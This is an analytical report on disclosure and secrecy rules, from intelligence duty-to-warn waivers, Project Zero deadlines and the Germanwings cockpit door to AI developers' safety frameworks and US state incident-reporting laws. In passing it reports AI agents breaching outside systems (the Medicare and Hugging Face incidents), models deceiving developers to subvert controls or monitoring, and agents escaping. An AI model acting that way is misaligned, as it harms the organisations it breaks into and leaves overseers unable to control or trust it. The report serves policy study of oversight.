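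A senior officer may waive the duty to warn on any of six grounds. The first three are that the victim already knows of the threat, is at risk only because of taking part in an armed conflict, or is reasonably believed to be a terrorist, drug trafficker or other violent criminal. The next two are that a warning would unduly endanger American personnel, sources, methods or operations, or those of a foreign government that supplied the information. The last is that there is no reasonable way to reach the victim. Agencies must keep records of their warnings and waivers.

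The grounds that protect sources and operations are the difficult ones. A warning can reveal that someone close to the plotters is talking to the Americans, and that person may then be killed. But the agency that would lose the source also decides whether the loss would be undue. A company that grants its own exceptions has the same conflict of interest, although what the agency stands to lose includes other people's lives.

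The best-known attempt to find out whether agencies had followed the directive came after Saudi agents murdered Jamal Khashoggi, a Saudi journalist who lived in the United States, at the Saudi consulate in Istanbul on 2 October 2018. The Washington Post then reported that American intelligence had intercepted Saudi officials discussing a plan to capture him. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University asked the agencies for records showing whether they had known of a threat to him and had warned him. It sued under the Freedom of Information Act, and the Committee to Protect Journalists joined the case.

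The intelligence agencies refused to confirm or deny that any such records existed, arguing that either answer would reveal something about what they collect and from whom. A State Department spokesman had said publicly that the United States had no advance knowledge of Khashoggi's disappearance, and the plaintiffs argued that the agencies could therefore no longer claim secrecy. In August 2021 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the agencies, holding that one department's statement was not an official acknowledgement by the others.

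The court did not decide whether anyone had breached the duty to warn, because the plaintiffs had sued for documents, not over a failure to warn. But the case suggests that outsiders would struggle to enforce the directive, since they could not find out whether the agencies had information that triggered the duty, let alone whether an officer had waived it. The duty can still be enforced, because inspectors general and the intelligence committees in Congress can ask for the records, but this depends on people who already have access to the secret.

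### Software flaws

Publishing a serious software flaw immediately tells attackers how to break in, but if the finder keeps it private indefinitely, the maker may never fix it. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, therefore gives makers a 90-day deadline to release a fix, and it applies the same terms to Google's own products.

If the maker fixes the flaw within 90 days, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users can install the update. Otherwise, it publishes when the 90 days run out, though a maker that is nearly ready can ask for up to 14 more days. The deadline falls to seven days when attackers are already using the flaw, since secrecy then protects users much less. In July 2025 the team also began announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which maker and product were affected and when the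 deadline would expire. These early notices contain no technical details. Companies that report AI incidents could likewise disclose that a problem exists without revealing how to exploit it.

Most makers meet the deadline. Of the 376 flaws that Project Zero reported under its standard deadline from 2019 to 2021, makers had fixed 351, or 93 per cent, by February 2022, when the team published its figures. In 2021 makers took an average of 52 days, compared with about 80 days three years earlier, and only one flaw went past both the deadline and the extra 14 days. These figures show that a firm deadline rarely ends in the publication of an unrepaired flaw, but they do not prove that the deadline made repairs faster, because many makers were also investing more in security for other reasons.

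When a disclosure deadline expires before a fix is released, the harm falls on users. In January 2015 Google's Project Zero published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft was due to release the fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Microsoft complained that Google was putting customers at risk for the sake of a principle. A month later Project Zero introduced its 14-day extension. This was a sensible change because it set the length of the exception in advance, so software makers did not each have to negotiate their own.

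The deadline has force because Project Zero already knows about the flaw and can publish it without the maker's consent. When an AI company finds a fault in its own model, there may be no outsider who can do that. A regulator can supply the pressure instead, as the NRC does for companies that build reactors. Under section 50.55(e) in the eCFR, these companies have 60 days from discovering a deviation to work out whether it could create a substantial safety hazard. If they can't finish in time, they must send an interim report within the same 60 days, describing what they are investigating and when they expect to finish. Sixty days would be much too long after an AI agent breaks into someone's computers, but the interim report shows that a company can disclose a problem before it finishes investigating.

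Governments also find software flaws, and may keep some secret so that their intelligence agencies can use them to spy on adversaries. Everyone who runs the same software then remains exposed. The US government handles this conflict through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017. When an agency discovers a flaw that is not publicly known, it must submit the flaw to a board with members from about ten departments and agencies. These include the CIA and the Defense Department, which may want to use the flaw, and the Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security departments, which represent people it may harm.

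The charter favours disclosing a flaw unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. The board considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage they could do and whether the maker can repair it. It weighs these against the flaw's value to spies and investigators, and also considers how American companies and foreign relations would be affected if people learned that the government had kept the flaw secret. If the members cannot agree, they vote, and an agency that loses can appeal. The board must reconsider each decision to withhold a flaw every year.

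The government has published few figures on how many flaws it discloses. In 2015 the National Security Agency (NSA) said that it had historically disclosed 91 per cent of the flaws that went through its internal review. It gave no total, and the other 9 per cent included flaws that makers had fixed before the agency could tell them. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence later reported that the government had disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, ten of them after reconsidering decisions from earlier years. Those ten are some evidence that the repeated reviews work. But the office did not report how many flaws the government kept secret, so outsiders cannot tell how strong the presumption of disclosure is in practice.

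Some flaws never reach the board. The charter recognises that agreements with foreign or private partners may restrict what the government can disclose. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside party to unlock the iPhone of a gunman in San Bernardino, California. It then said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had not bought the rights to the technical details. An agency that wants to avoid the process therefore has a reason to buy a tool without learning how it works.

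The board's members can also misjudge how long a secret will last. For years the NSA exploited a flaw in Windows with a tool called EternalBlue. Microsoft released a repair in March 2017, reportedly after the agency learned that the tool had been stolen and warned the company. The thieves published EternalBlue in April, and in May the WannaCry attack used it to disable computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. This was before the 2017 charter, although an earlier version of the process existed. Slow updating was also partly to blame, since the repair had been available for two months. Even so, anyone weighing the benefit of keeping a flaw secret should account for the chance that the secret will get out.

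### The locked door on Germanwings 9525

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, airlines fitted cockpit doors that hijackers could not force open. The designers foresaw that the pilots might fall ill, so cabin crew on an Airbus A320 can enter an emergency code that opens the door after a short delay. They also foresaw that a hijacker might force a crew member to reveal the code, so a pilot inside can refuse entry with a switch that disables the keypad for several minutes.

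On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525 left the cockpit. The co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, then set the aircraft to descend. The captain asked to come back in, and someone struck the door violently, but Lubitz did not open it. The aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps about ten minutes after the descent began, killing all 150 people on board.

The door worked as its designers intended. They assumed the danger would come from outside the cockpit, so they gave the final decision to whoever was inside. This strict ranking was built into the lock, and nobody in the cabin could override it. A stronger code for the captain would have helped on this flight, but a hijacker who captured the captain on another flight could have used it too. European regulators responded by recommending that two authorised people stay in the cockpit at all times. In 2016 they allowed airlines to decide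 for themselves after assessing the risks, and Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, dropped the practice in 2017. A second person helps protect against a dangerous insider without weakening the door, but the practice also means that more people spend time in the cockpit.

Secrecy mattered too. The BEA, France's accident investigation agency, reported in 2016 that a doctor had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment for Lubitz two weeks before the crash. No doctor told the airline or the aviation authority, and Lubitz hid his condition, probably in part because he feared losing his right to fly. German law punishes doctors who breach a patient's confidence unless disclosure is necessary to avert an imminent danger, but the BEA found no clear guidance on when a threat to public safety outweighed confidentiality.

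A doctor in that position knew that speaking wrongly could be a crime, and could only guess whether the exception applied. Staying silent was therefore safer for the doctor, even if it was worse for the passengers. The BEA recommended clear rules on when doctors should inform the authorities, and legal protection for those who do so in good faith. These measures might not have saved this flight, since doctors can't report what a patient successfully conceals. Strict reporting duties can also deter pilots from seeking treatment. Aviation's confidential reporting system tries to solve a related problem with the reporting of errors and near misses.

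### What carries over to AI

A strict ranking works best when cases are much alike. The NRC, for example, ranks the uses of insurance money after a reactor accident. If stabilising and decontaminating the reactor would cost more than $100 million, the money must go first to making it safe and then to cleaning it up. AI conflicts vary too much for a general ranking, but a company could adopt a narrow one, such as a ban on withholding information about an incident merely because it is embarrassing.

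OSHA's rule avoids the conflict of interest better than the others, because an outsider with a patient to treat makes the decision. An organisation whose systems an AI agent has entered is in a weaker position than the clinician, because it may not know about the entry. The Australian government, for instance, could not have asked OpenAI about the Medicare breach before learning of it. The developer would therefore have to give the first notice without being asked, and the recipient could then decide how much detail it needed to protect itself.

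The nuclear rules depend on a person at the plant whose federal licence gives them some independence from their employer. Staff at AI companies have no such licence. A developer can name an officer on duty and let that person notify an authority without further approval, but the company still controls the officer's pay and promotion. Legal protection could provide some of the missing independence.

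Deadlines carry over better to incidents than to capabilities. A software maker can usually repair a flaw within 90 days, after which the details are much less dangerous. A developer may be unable to repair a model's ability to help make a weapon, especially if it has already released the weights, and a method published on day 90 could remain dangerous for years. A deadline for telling an authority doesn't have this problem. If their contracts allowed it, outside testers could also set deadlines for publishing incidents, as Irregular might have done when it told four developers about their models' breaches in July 2026.

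A standing panel is probably too slow for the first notice of an incident. It is better suited to deciding whether to publish findings about a dangerous capability, because a few weeks of discussion may do less harm than a hasty announcement. Its members should include representatives of those at risk, and it should publish how many findings it withholds and how many it releases.

| Form of rule | Examples | Where it breaks down | What could carry over to AI |
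|---|---|---|---|
| Strict ranking | Ban on classifying information to avoid embarrassment; cockpit door | Officials can give another reason; nobody can correct a case the authors did not foresee | A ban on secrecy for reputation alone |
| Default with exceptions | Duty to warn; trade secrets outside emergencies | Intelligence agencies approve their own waivers, and outsiders cannot see them | Written grounds for silence, and records that an independent reviewer can inspect |
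| Emergency override | Suspension of nuclear security; chemical identity for a clinician; emergency release of classified information | Someone must recognise the emergency, and a mere permission may go unused | Immediate notice to the few people who need it, with paperwork afterwards |
| Deadline | Project Zero; interim reports to the NRC | The date may arrive before a repair, and somebody must be able to enforce it | An interim report while the investigation continues |
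| Standing panel | Vulnerabilities Equities Process | Partner agreements can bypass it, and the public cannot count what it withholds | Members with opposing interests, and yearly review of each decision to withhold |

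## What have AI developers promised to disclose?

AI developers have mainly promised to publish regular assessments of their models. They have promised much less about warning a specific authority or victim of a specific danger by a fixed date. Most of these promises appear in safety frameworks, documents that explain how a company will manage catastrophic risks. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, whose frameworks are among the most detailed, ranks safety, security and secrecy by priority.

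The verbs in a framework show how far a company has committed itself. If a company says it "will" publish something, outsiders can check whether it did. If it says it "aims to" publish, it has committed only to trying, and if it says it "may" publish, it has made no commitment.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Its main disclosure is a Risk Report, which Anthropic "will publish" every three to six months. Each report describes the evidence about the models' dangerous capabilities and behaviour, the safeguards in place, and why the company believes the benefits justify the risks. It covers every publicly available model, as well as any model used only by Anthropic's staff if the company determines that it significantly raises the risk from misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals its developers did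 not intend) or from automated research.

Anthropic also promises a separate analysis of such an internal model within 30 days of determining that it poses these greater risks, but it sets no deadline for making that determination. The policy would not require Anthropic to publish anything before release about an internal model that could help to make a biological weapon but posed no unusual risk of misalignment or automated research. It makes some sense not to inform the public, who cannot yet use the model, but governments have more reason to know, since someone might steal the weights.

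The policy makes one promise to inform governments about weapons. Once a model can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic "will" identify the most worrying ways to carry out an attack with such weapons and share them with policymakers, along with its recommendations. The policy sets no deadline and does not explicitly promise to tell policymakers which model has crossed the threshold.

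Anthropic "will aim to minimize" what it removes from the public version of a Risk Report, but lists four reasons why it "may" redact material: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. The legal obligations include contracts with third parties, so Anthropic can create a reason for secrecy by signing a confidentiality agreement. It does not rank the four reasons, or explain what happens when a trade secret would also help people judge a danger. It also describes the list as incomplete, so other reasons could include avoiding embarrassment. A ban on secrecy that only protects reputation, like the one in the US order on classified information, would rule out that reason.

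Since July the policy has required Anthropic to disclose that each redaction exists, and the company will "aim to give a brief justification". Readers can therefore see that something is missing, which the plaintiffs in the Khashoggi case could not establish.

Anthropic's employees see more than the public does. All staff with regular clearance receive a report with minimal redactions, and at least 200 people receive the complete version. Before July, everyone with regular clearance was entitled to the complete version. Anthropic narrowed the group because some information that is important to the risk assessment is also highly sensitive, especially as the company grows. In this conflict between need-to-know restrictions and safety review, Anthropic mostly favoured security, but at least 200 people can still object if the public version is misleading.

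Anthropic may withhold from external reviewers only what the law forbids it to share, or what it must withhold to protect its legal rights. Its policy explicitly rules out redacting the reviewers' copies merely because information is sensitive or might leak. The reviewers publish their comments, including on whether the public redactions strike "a reasonable balance" between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency. This is the closest the policy comes to a priority rule, although reviewers can only criticise a redaction, not reverse it.

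Anthropic must obtain a full external review only when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is also "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. A report is significantly redacted if readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge the company's conclusions. Anthropic could therefore heavily redact a report about biological weapons without having to obtain a review if none of the models it covered were highly capable. Since April 2026, however, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps to choose Anthropic's directors, has been able to request a review. It must also approve the reviewers.

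The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the policy, approve each report. They also decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with a model. They then inform the board and the trust. Both must also approve the report if the decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk that other developers already create.

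Anthropic's employees can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and the company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. If it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it "will promptly notify the Board" and "may provide public notice", so it has promised to tell only its directors.

Anthropic does not promise in the policy to tell an authority or a victim about an incident. It may still have a duty to report incidents, since it handles legal requirements that go beyond the policy in separate documents, but its best-known safety promises add nothing to that duty.

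### OpenAI's incident reports

OpenAI has written more about incidents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May, explains how the company meets legal requirements, including those of California and the European Union. Under the framework, staff assess a possible incident according to an internal response plan and investigate it. They then consider whether the law requires a report or whether "any other type of external outreach is advisable". If the law requires a report, OpenAI "will gather relevant information" and report to the authorities "within the required deadlines".

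The framework firmly commits OpenAI only to reports that the law requires. Otherwise, OpenAI decides whether to tell anyone, and the framework does not name the person who decides. It also does not specifically promise to notify affected organisations. Three weeks after OpenAI published the framework, one of the company's models gained access to the Australian Medicare statistics.

The framework also describes the information for a report as coming from "the investigation and remediation phase". A legal deadline could force OpenAI to report sooner, but the framework does not commit it to giving early notice with partial information. When Jason Kwon later endorsed such notices at the Australian inquiry, he went further than the company's written promise.

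OpenAI lists no grounds for withholding information from its incident reports. Without a general duty to disclose, it needs no such exceptions, so their absence does not show a commitment to openness.

OpenAI documents its risk assessments of models in a Model Report and publishes details in system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards at launch. For a model covered by EU law, it will update the report "as appropriate" after a new assessment if it has reason to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. It also decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It may skip an update if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. Skipping the update avoids duplicated work, but release plans can change. OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, because it needed more time to meet its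 safety standards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers practices that go beyond the law. The company used the April 2025 version through the summer of 2026. On 18 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version was on its way. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI still relied on the existing framework when it gave its Astra model the highest rating for cyber capability. It had apparently not published the new version by early December.

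OpenAI has since announced other changes. In September it disclosed six safety incidents and began introducing a new process for reporting safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explained that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before release. The company's safety advisers and a committee of its foundation's board "may" review or oversee these decisions. The mandatory review is a stronger safeguard than the framework had described, but OpenAI can decide when the board committee gets involved.

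### Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Microsoft

Google DeepMind has made one of the few promises to tell governments about a dangerous capability. Under the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it aims to share information with the appropriate authorities if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Because the risk must be unmitigated, the promise does not apply if Google DeepMind believes its safeguards work, and the government may never have the chance to question that belief.

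xAI's 2025 framework has a trigger closer to the intelligence agencies' duty to warn. If xAI learned of an imminent threat of a seriously harmful event, the steps it would potentially take include immediately notifying law enforcement. This covers an emergency well, but a test result usually gives no sign of an imminent attack. Meta's and Microsoft's frameworks from 2025 deal mainly with whether to develop or release a model, and much less with whom to warn.

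| Promise | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Grounds for withholding | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Risk Report | Regular schedule | Public; fuller versions for staff and any external reviewers | Every three to six months | Legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety, privacy and other reasons | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anthropic: analysis of an internal model | Company finds significantly greater risk from misalignment or automated research | Public | 30 days after the finding | None stated separately | Not named |
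| OpenAI: incident report | Company finds that the law requires a report | Authorities | Set by law | None stated | Not named |
| OpenAI: updated Model Report | Basis for accepting a model's risks no longer holds | Not named | None; company considers updates every six months | None stated | Not named |
| Google DeepMind (2025): notice of a capability | Critical capability with an unmitigated and material risk to public safety | Government authorities | None | Confidential and proprietary information | Company |
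| xAI (2025): notice of a threat | Imminent threat of serious harm | Law enforcement | Immediate | None stated for this notice | Company |

### How researchers scored the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation SaferAI compared twelve companies' safety frameworks using 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Four equally weighted groups of criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and governs its decisions. One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

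Stelling and colleagues scored each criterion from 0 to 100 per cent, giving more credit for a firm commitment than for a statement that a company "may consider" something. The median overall score was only 18 per cent. They deliberately set a demanding standard, so a score of 18 per cent doesn't mean that a company manages only 18 per cent of its risks. But the demanding standard doesn't fully explain the low scores, because a company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

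| Company | Overall score | Governance score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 20% |
| Best provision on every criterion | 54% | 75% |

Sharing information with governments and other developers is only one of the 65 criteria, so a company's total score is a poor guide to how readily it would report a danger. The governance scores are somewhat more relevant because they cover transparency, but they also cover audits, board oversight and company culture.

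The finding most relevant to priority rules is that most companies did not make clear who had the final say or a veto. They used phrases such as "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was zero. Even a well-written priority rule would be hard to apply in a company like that, because nobody could tell whose decision counted.

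The scores measure what companies wrote, and their practice can be better or worse. xAI, for instance, promised to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them. The ranking also depends on the method. Another assessor, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent, because it considered their wider safety practices. Stelling and colleagues disclosed that SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 per cent. The scores for the top two companies are already out of date, because Anthropic has since replaced the May 2025 policy that the researchers assessed, and OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework after the study.

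Vague wording may be deliberate. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation is unclear. A company's lawyers can reduce the risk of a fine by changing "will" to "may", so making promises enforceable could lead companies to promise less.

### Joint pledges

In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to share information about safety risks and dangerous capabilities with one another and with governments, but set no deadlines. They intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

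At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a larger group of companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to be open about how they carried them out, except where openness would increase risk or reveal more sensitive commercial information than the benefit to society justified. Even then, they were to share the details, as appropriate, with trusted bodies such as their home governments. This is closer to a priority rule than anything in Anthropic's or OpenAI's frameworks, because it provides for weighing commercial secrecy against the public benefit and for sharing what remains secret in confidence, though each company does the weighing itself. When Stelling and colleagues did their study, the twelve companies they assessed had published frameworks, but six others that had made the same promise, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not.

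The White House Accord of September 2026 focuses on oversight inside companies. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed it with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The administration was considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

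The signatories met officials on 3 December and agreed on dates, according to a White House statement quoted in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process to ensure its models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways. The companies "committed to" having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the same date to review their compliance.

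None of these dates is a deadline for telling a government or a victim about an incident. An auditor could still make concealment harder, because someone outside the company would know what had happened. How much harder depends on whether the auditor is allowed to tell anyone besides the client.

OpenAI has gone further than those dates require. In November it signed agreements with four outside evaluators (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) and linked the work to its commitments under the Accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that evaluators can see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them. METR will study alignment and monitoring in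 the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.

OpenAI says public reports will follow. If the evaluators can publish bad news without OpenAI's consent, they will have some of the power that Project Zero has over software makers. Otherwise, the company will keep control of the most important disclosures.

### Do the promises last?

Anthropic made the AI industry's best-known safety promise and later withdrew it. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. The original 2023 policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version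 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment with narrower promises.

Under the current version, Anthropic will delay development if it has or will soon have a highly capable model, clearly leads its competitors, and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may resume once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker. It may pause in other circumstances but has not promised to.

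Anthropic gave competition as its reason. If one developer pauses while others continue with weaker safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace of development, and the developer that paused can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic therefore separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that the best way to carry out those recommendations is probably for third parties, such as national regulators, to judge every developer's case for safety.

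Critics accused Anthropic of breaking its promise. The company replied that it had always intended the policy to be "a living document", and that an unconditional pause by one company could leave the world less safe.

The critics are right that the earlier wording was not conditional on what competitors did. Precommitment is also meant for the situation Anthropic described, and the company released itself from the commitment when, by its own account, that situation had "not yet arisen". But its argument about competition is serious, and publishing the change and its reasons was more honest than leaving the promise in place and ignoring it when it applied. The episode is good evidence that a voluntary pledge can fail under competitive pressure, but weaker evidence about whether the pledge was wise.

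Anthropic also dropped a promise about disclosure, though this attracted less attention. In version 2.2, it committed to notifying a relevant US government entity if a model needed stronger protections than ASL-2, the company's basic set of safeguards. Version 3.4 has no such clause, and the change log lists no removal after version 3.0, so Anthropic evidently removed the clause in the February rewrite.

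Competition does not explain this change nearly as well. A pause can delay a developer by months, but a confidential notice to a government office takes little time and gives rivals almost nothing. The old clause was also limited, since it covered capabilities rather than incidents, set no deadline and relied on Anthropic's own assessment of its models. Anthropic could argue that the new Risk Reports give officials more information than a brief notice would, and that new laws have made the clause unnecessary. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it presented the new measures as a way to increase transparency and accountability. The Risk Reports may well do so for the public, but they are a poor substitute for notifying the government directly, because officials may have to wait months for a report and then receive only the redacted version.

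Some of Anthropic's other revisions strengthened its promises. After February, it gave the trust the power to request external reviews and required itself to disclose redactions. Other revisions weakened its promises at convenient moments. In May 2025, eight days before it first applied its ASL-3 security standard to a model, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard had to cover. It argued that the dangers in question did not depend much on employees stealing weights. That may be true, but the timing makes it hard for outsiders to judge.

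An earlier revision shows that a precise promise is useful and that a company can easily relax it. In its version history, Anthropic (2026) records that in 2024 it completed a set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had led to rushed testing. Outsiders know about the delay because the policy set a specific deadline and Anthropic reported missing it. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic also promised to publish a report on the risk of sabotage for each future model that was clearly more capable. It kept that promise for Claude Opus 4.6, publishing the report on 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite.

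Stelling and colleagues found that some other companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. xAI's draft framework set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyber capability, and in August it published a final framework that left those thresholds out. xAI did not break a formal promise, because the thresholds were only in a draft. But when a company removes a threshold that its model has already crossed, outsiders have little reason to trust its future thresholds.

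The companies' own procedures do little to prevent this. At Anthropic, the board approves changes to the policy after consulting the trust, and the company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect. At OpenAI, a board committee oversees material changes to the framework, and the company may publish them up to 30 days after making them. Neither company has to wait before putting a weaker rule into effect, even one that lets it withhold more information.

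## What does the law require, and what may be withheld?

Three US states have passed laws that require frontier developers to report certain AI incidents, but few events are serious or specific enough to qualify. The laws also let developers remove sensitive material from the safety documents they publish, and give officials no express right to read what was removed. European Union rules cover more kinds of incident and give the regulator a fuller account, which it must keep confidential. The US federal government has no general law on reporting AI incidents, although officials told developers in October 2026 that reporting was "not optional".

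### Critical safety incidents

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of its RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and Illinois followed with SB 315 in July. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does Illinois's, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Illinois borrowed many of its law's core duties from the other two states, as the law firm Latham & Watkins noted in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

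All three laws apply to companies that train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. These companies must report every "critical safety incident". Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the term covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
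- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or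 something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

A developer therefore has to report the theft of a model's weights only if it leads to death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights, the developer would have no duty under these provisions to tell the state until someone had been killed or injured, and by then the best chance of limiting the damage might have passed. The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 define a critical safety incident more broadly. According to the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they also include a theft of weights that causes only loss of property. This wider definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but it does not extend the company's duty to report.

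Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that three of the four categories require actual harm, and that the government and the public will usually already know about harm on that scale. Only the deception category can apply before harm occurs, and a developer has to report under it only if every condition is met. Each condition is open to dispute. For example, an agent that breaks through a barrier may have deceived its developer, or it may have used every available means to finish its task. Arnold and Llerena consider the catastrophic-risk condition the hardest to satisfy when an incident has caused little damage, and they doubt that the laws would have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face.

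They also object that the definition can force a company to investigate before it reports. A company may need a long investigation to establish whether its model deceived anyone, but officials need the report to decide whether an investigation is necessary. Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of information that is unexpected, that reveals advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or that exposes a failure of safety or security. Such a broad requirement could produce more trivial reports than an agency can handle. They reply that a short report takes little work, so lawmakers can ask for many of them and keep the narrow definitions for more demanding disclosures. This seems right for the present state laws, which require only a few lines about each incident.

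New York's RAISE Act originally used a wider definition than California's. The first version covered theft or escape of model weights, critical failures of technical or administrative controls, and unauthorised use of a model, according to the National Law Review. These events counted only if they gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but nobody had to be injured first. The final version adopted California's definition. A single definition makes it easier for a company to comply in several states, but officials would have learned more under New York's original one.

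### Deadlines, recipients and penalties

California gives a developer 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York allows 72 hours, and the report goes to a new office within the Department of Financial Services. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also allows 72 hours and requires the developer to tell both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general.

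The wording that determines when a reporting period begins can matter as much as the period's length. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot postpone the deadline by delaying its formal conclusion. In California, the period begins when the developer "discovers" the incident, which leaves more room for argument about when the developer discovered that an unexplained event was an incident.

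All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that this provision survived New York's amendments. The developer must then inform a suitable authority, such as the police. This requirement resembles the intelligence agencies' duty to warn, but it applies only to events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident, so a test showing that a model could help someone make a nerve agent would not trigger it.

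The reports can be very short. A developer must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" describing it. The state reporting forms also include a question about whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more after filing "may" amend its report but does not have to. An official could receive a compliant report and still not know how an agent escaped, how long it was at large or whether it could escape again.

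Separate provisions cover capabilities. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments before or when it deploys a new model. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule, but the other two states must agree to any change. None of these provisions requires a prompt warning when a test reveals a dangerous capability in an unreleased model.

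The penalties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must report its incidents but faces no civil penalty under these laws if it doesn't. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation. The amending bill that the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January sets the limit at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Illinois has the same limits. Only the state's attorney general can sue.

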